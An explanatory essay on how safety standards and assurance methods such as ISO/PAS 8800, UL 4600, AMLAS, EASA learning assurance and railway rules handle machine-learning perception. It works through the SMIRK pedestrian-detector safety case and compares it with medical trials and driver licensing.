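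ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI in cars. Engineers start an assurance argument when development begins and trace every safety requirement to data requirements and back. They test the AI system alone and inside the car, monitor it in use, and must approve it again after any modification. A retrained network is therefore treated as a new component, although the document doesn't specify how much of the old evidence still applies. ISO issued it as a "publicly available specification", which is more provisional than a full standard.

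Goodloe lists UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, among the early efforts in this field. It requires the manufacturer to make a safety case, which is an argument that the product is safe, and to have an independent assessor check it. Once the product is in use, the manufacturer must also track indicators that would show whether a claim in the argument is false. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so the manufacturer must propose one and defend it.

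American carmakers follow all these standards voluntarily. The federal rule on pedestrian braking instead requires a car to pass a fixed set of track tests. Such tests are easier to enforce, but they cover only the situations the regulator chose.

### One claim about a pedestrian detector

Standards like these leave engineers to work out what makes an argument sufficient. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this, developed at the University of York. Its six stages run from the hazards of the whole system to the installed network, and each supplies part of the safety case.

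Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and published the complete safety case. It took 34 documents, although SMIRK drives only on rural roads in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The claim that its detector identifies pedestrians well enough depends on these steps:

| Step | What the engineers did | What they had to infer |
|---|---|---|
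| From car to component | Analysed the hazards, then required the component to identify any pedestrian the car would reach in under four seconds | The analysis left out no important hazard |
| From requirement to number | Set a minimum accuracy of 93% within 80 metres | A car with such a detector is safe enough |
| From number to data | Specified the figures, distances and viewing angles, then generated images | Images that meet the specification resemble those in use |
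| From data to result | Counted the detector's successes on 208,884 images | The success rate also holds for images nobody tested |
| From detector to car | Ran 38 scenarios, then repeated them with small random changes | The car will behave as well in other scenarios |

Every entry in the last column is an inductive step or a judgement. The only deductive step is the arithmetic of comparing a measured rate with its limit.

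The 93 per cent comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later in the simulator, but they did not derive it from an acceptable crash rate. AMLAS does not provide that derivation either, because it assumes that the safety requirements given to the learned component are correct and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole car. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) keep the same assumption in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, which extends the method to components that learn by trial and error.

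For the data, AMLAS requires engineers to argue that the images are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. On accuracy, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors once the three specialists who labelled the images settled their disagreements by discussion instead of by majority vote. To check balance, SMIRK's developers compared their simulated pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics. Men make up 57 per cent of the pedestrians killed but 50 per cent of the simulated ones, because the developers deliberately added women. The check is sensible, but it covers only age and sex, and the range of clothing depended on what the simulator's catalogue offered.

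SMIRK's detector did well on the final test images but raised 0.21 false alarms per 100 images within 80 metres, above the limit of 0.1. The system therefore has a second network, which rejects supposed pedestrians that look unlike the training images. This reduced false alarms to 0.015 per 100 images but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, or 3.2 per cent of the images, still below the limit of 7 per cent.

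This average hides a problem with one figure, the construction worker. He accounted for more than nine-tenths of the additional misses, probably because his work clothes were unlike anything the training figures wore. If he appears in a third of the images at this range, the system missed him in almost 9 per cent of the images that include him, which is above the limit. The network meant to prevent ghost braking therefore made the system worse at finding a person in unfamiliar clothes, even though SMIRK's own requirements include identifying pedestrians whatever their appearance.

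Another requirement covers sequences of five consecutive images. The written requirement lets the system miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3 per cent. The complete system scored 2.3 per cent, which meets the table's limit but not the written one. Outsiders can notice this only because the team published everything. A safety case depends on people reading it carefully, and companies rarely let outsiders read theirs.

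In the simulated drives, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The remaining 13 scenarios tested for ghost braking with cones, spheres, cubes and pyramids, and the car never braked for them. These 13 scenarios are weak evidence about real streets, which also contain dogs, statues and bin bags. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data are especially limited here because a simulator contains only what someone has put in it.

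AMLAS requires test results over a "sufficient range of inputs", and engineers have to justify in writing why their range is sufficient. The method makes inductive steps, such as the one in the construction worker example, easier to find and criticise, but they remain inductive.

### Aircraft

Learned components fit badly with aviation's strict rules for tracing each piece of software to a requirement. According to slides NASA published in 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reasoned that existing methods of development assurance are not adapted to learning. Its response is *learning assurance*, which extends the checks on development to the data, the training process and the trained model. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers AI that assists a person (Level 1) and AI that works together with a person (Level 2). At both levels, someone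 may still catch the AI's mistakes.

In November 2025 EASA turned this work into its first proposal for rules on AI. EASA's page on the proposal describes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

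In parallel, a joint committee of two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presented the development process that was to form its core. The committee first planned to publish the standard at the end of 2024. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and the new target for publication is June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE scheduled the supporting information for June 2027, so even on that timetable engineers in late 2026 would have to apply the standard without it.

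Goodloe recommends a more cautious approach: using machine learning first where engineers can write a specification. For example, a network might manage an aircraft's fuel with much less computing power than a conventional program, and engineers know what correct fuel management is. This approach would let aviation keep its existing kind of assurance, but it would exclude networks that detect runway obstacles in camera images.

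### Trains

A driverless train on an open line must detect people and objects on the track without making needless emergency stops, so it can fail in the same two ways as the braking car. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, found that railways had less guidance than cars or aircraft. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, mentions AI but does not explain when a railway may use it or how to certify it. Thomas and Conrad expected railways to adapt methods from the car and aircraft industries over the following years.

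European rules give railways three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning, and driverless metros are not similar enough for comparison because they run in a protected environment. That leaves explicit estimation, which the German research project safe.trAIn used to arrive at a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent per demand. By the rule of three, about 300 encounters without a failure would support that figure, and an ordinary test programme can include that many.

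A perception system could be compared with a human train driver, but estimates of how well drivers perform differ greatly. One simple assumption is that a driver makes one error in 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding standard. However, a study of real accidents found that drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. The same detector could look dangerous against the first figure and excellent against the second, so the choice of figure may affect its assessment more than another year of testing would.

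### Narrower operating conditions

Developers can make these arguments easier by restricting the conditions in which the system operates. SMIRK's engineers excluded darkness, rain, other traffic and speeds above 70 km/h, so they needed no images of those conditions. A narrower operational domain contains fewer kinds of situation, so a test sample of a given size represents it better.

Thomas and Conrad describe a further refinement in which engineers divide the domain into many *micro operational design domains*, each with its own requirement, training images and tests. Like separate estimates for each situation, this exposes gaps that an overall score would hide, but it takes many more tests.

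A restriction adds the claim that the car is inside the domain whenever the system is active. This claim is sometimes much easier to support than the original one. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a detector approved only for daylight, in a car that measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. Engineers can specify "too dark" as a number from a light sensor, but they have no specification of that kind for pedestrians.

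Other restrictions are written down but cannot be enforced. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so a person lying in the road is outside the domain. But the car cannot keep such people off the road, and detecting them would require solving the perception problem that the restriction was meant to avoid.

Recognising unfamiliar input is difficult in general. SMIRK's developers first gave their second network the whole camera image. It showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone changed too little of the image to be detected. They then gave it only the area around the supposed pedestrian. At close range it still could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person, so they turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

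### Medicines, breast screening and driving tests

One might object that it seems arbitrary for engineers to demand formal justification for learned components when inductive evidence is accepted for medicines and human drivers. Doctors prescribe medicines whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that patients do better with them. Examiners license drivers after a short test, without any specification of what a pedestrian looks like.

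A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how good such evidence can be. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

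Later diagnoses showed which cancers the screening had missed, so nobody had to define cancer in terms of pixels for this trial. Random assignment made the two groups comparable. The result is a good reason to use the AI in similar screening programmes, and a proof about the network would add little.

The trial could measure this difference because misses are common, with AI screening missing 19.5 per cent of cancers. To show a miss rate a million times smaller, about 1 in 5 million, researchers would need some 15 million women with cancer and no misses. If the AI led to a disastrous error in one woman in a million, the trial would also have had only about a 5 per cent chance of including even one case among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group. The trial left some doubt even about cancers diagnosed between screenings, a fairly common outcome. They were 12 per cent less common in the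 AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The objection therefore holds for some uses of learned components but not others. Crash statistics can show whether automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes, which is a question like the one in the Swedish trial. But no trial of this kind could verify a requirement of at most one false stop in a million hours, or one catastrophic failure in a billion. Medicine seldom needs to demonstrate such low rates, because a treatment only has to do more good than harm compared with the alternatives, and doctors keep looking for rare side effects after approval.

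The comparison with human drivers has a different weakness. A driving test is short because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who stops for pedestrians during the test will also recognise a person in a wheelchair, so the examiner need not check. Goodloe discusses proposals to license learned components as people are licensed, and notes that human licences often also require a minimum age, and sometimes years of supervised practice. Nobody knows what would count as equivalent maturity in a network. A fault in a network is also present in every car that uses it, whereas a poor driver drives only one car at a time.

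### Sufficient correctness

In a keynote in July 2026, Shaw argued that software engineers should give up the idea that enough information would let them reason their way to correctness. Much of what makes software suitable for its purpose never gets into a specification, because it consists of expert habits, unspoken expectations and unwritten reasons. Since engineers already settle for software that is good enough, Shaw proposes that they openly make *sufficient correctness* their goal.

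How much confidence is sufficient depends on how bad a failure would be and how likely a person is to notice a problem and step in. Shaw proposes that engineers choose the properties that matter for each application, decide how much confidence each one needs, and pick the cheapest combination of methods that provides it. These methods can include proof, testing and expert judgement. Shaw also suggests replacing the fixed specification with a growing set of records, each giving a property, its value, how credible the value is and where it came from. For SMIRK, one record would give the maximum allowed miss rate within 50 metres, which is 7 per cent. Another would give the measured rate, 3.2 per cent, and list simulated images as the source, so a reader could see at once that the figure has little credibility for a real street.

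This describes engineering practice better than the ideal of complete proof does, and it suits perception, where complete proof is unattainable. But someone still has to argue, for the particular use, why a detector with a 7 per cent miss rate is sufficiently correct when one with a 10 per cent miss rate would not be. Shaw accepts this, and writes that giving up on formal correctness "imposes a new obligation" to decide how much confidence each important property requires.

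The argument has to be made again when the use changes. Shaw warns that successful products tend to be given new responsibilities, and that the required confidence should rise with them. An AI that supports a radiologist might later read mammograms alone, which the Swedish trial did not test. A carmaker might move its pedestrian detector from a car with an attentive driver to a driverless taxi. Nobody in the taxi can brake when the detector misses someone, so under ISO 26262 the hazard would rise from level B to level D, although the network and its test record are the same.
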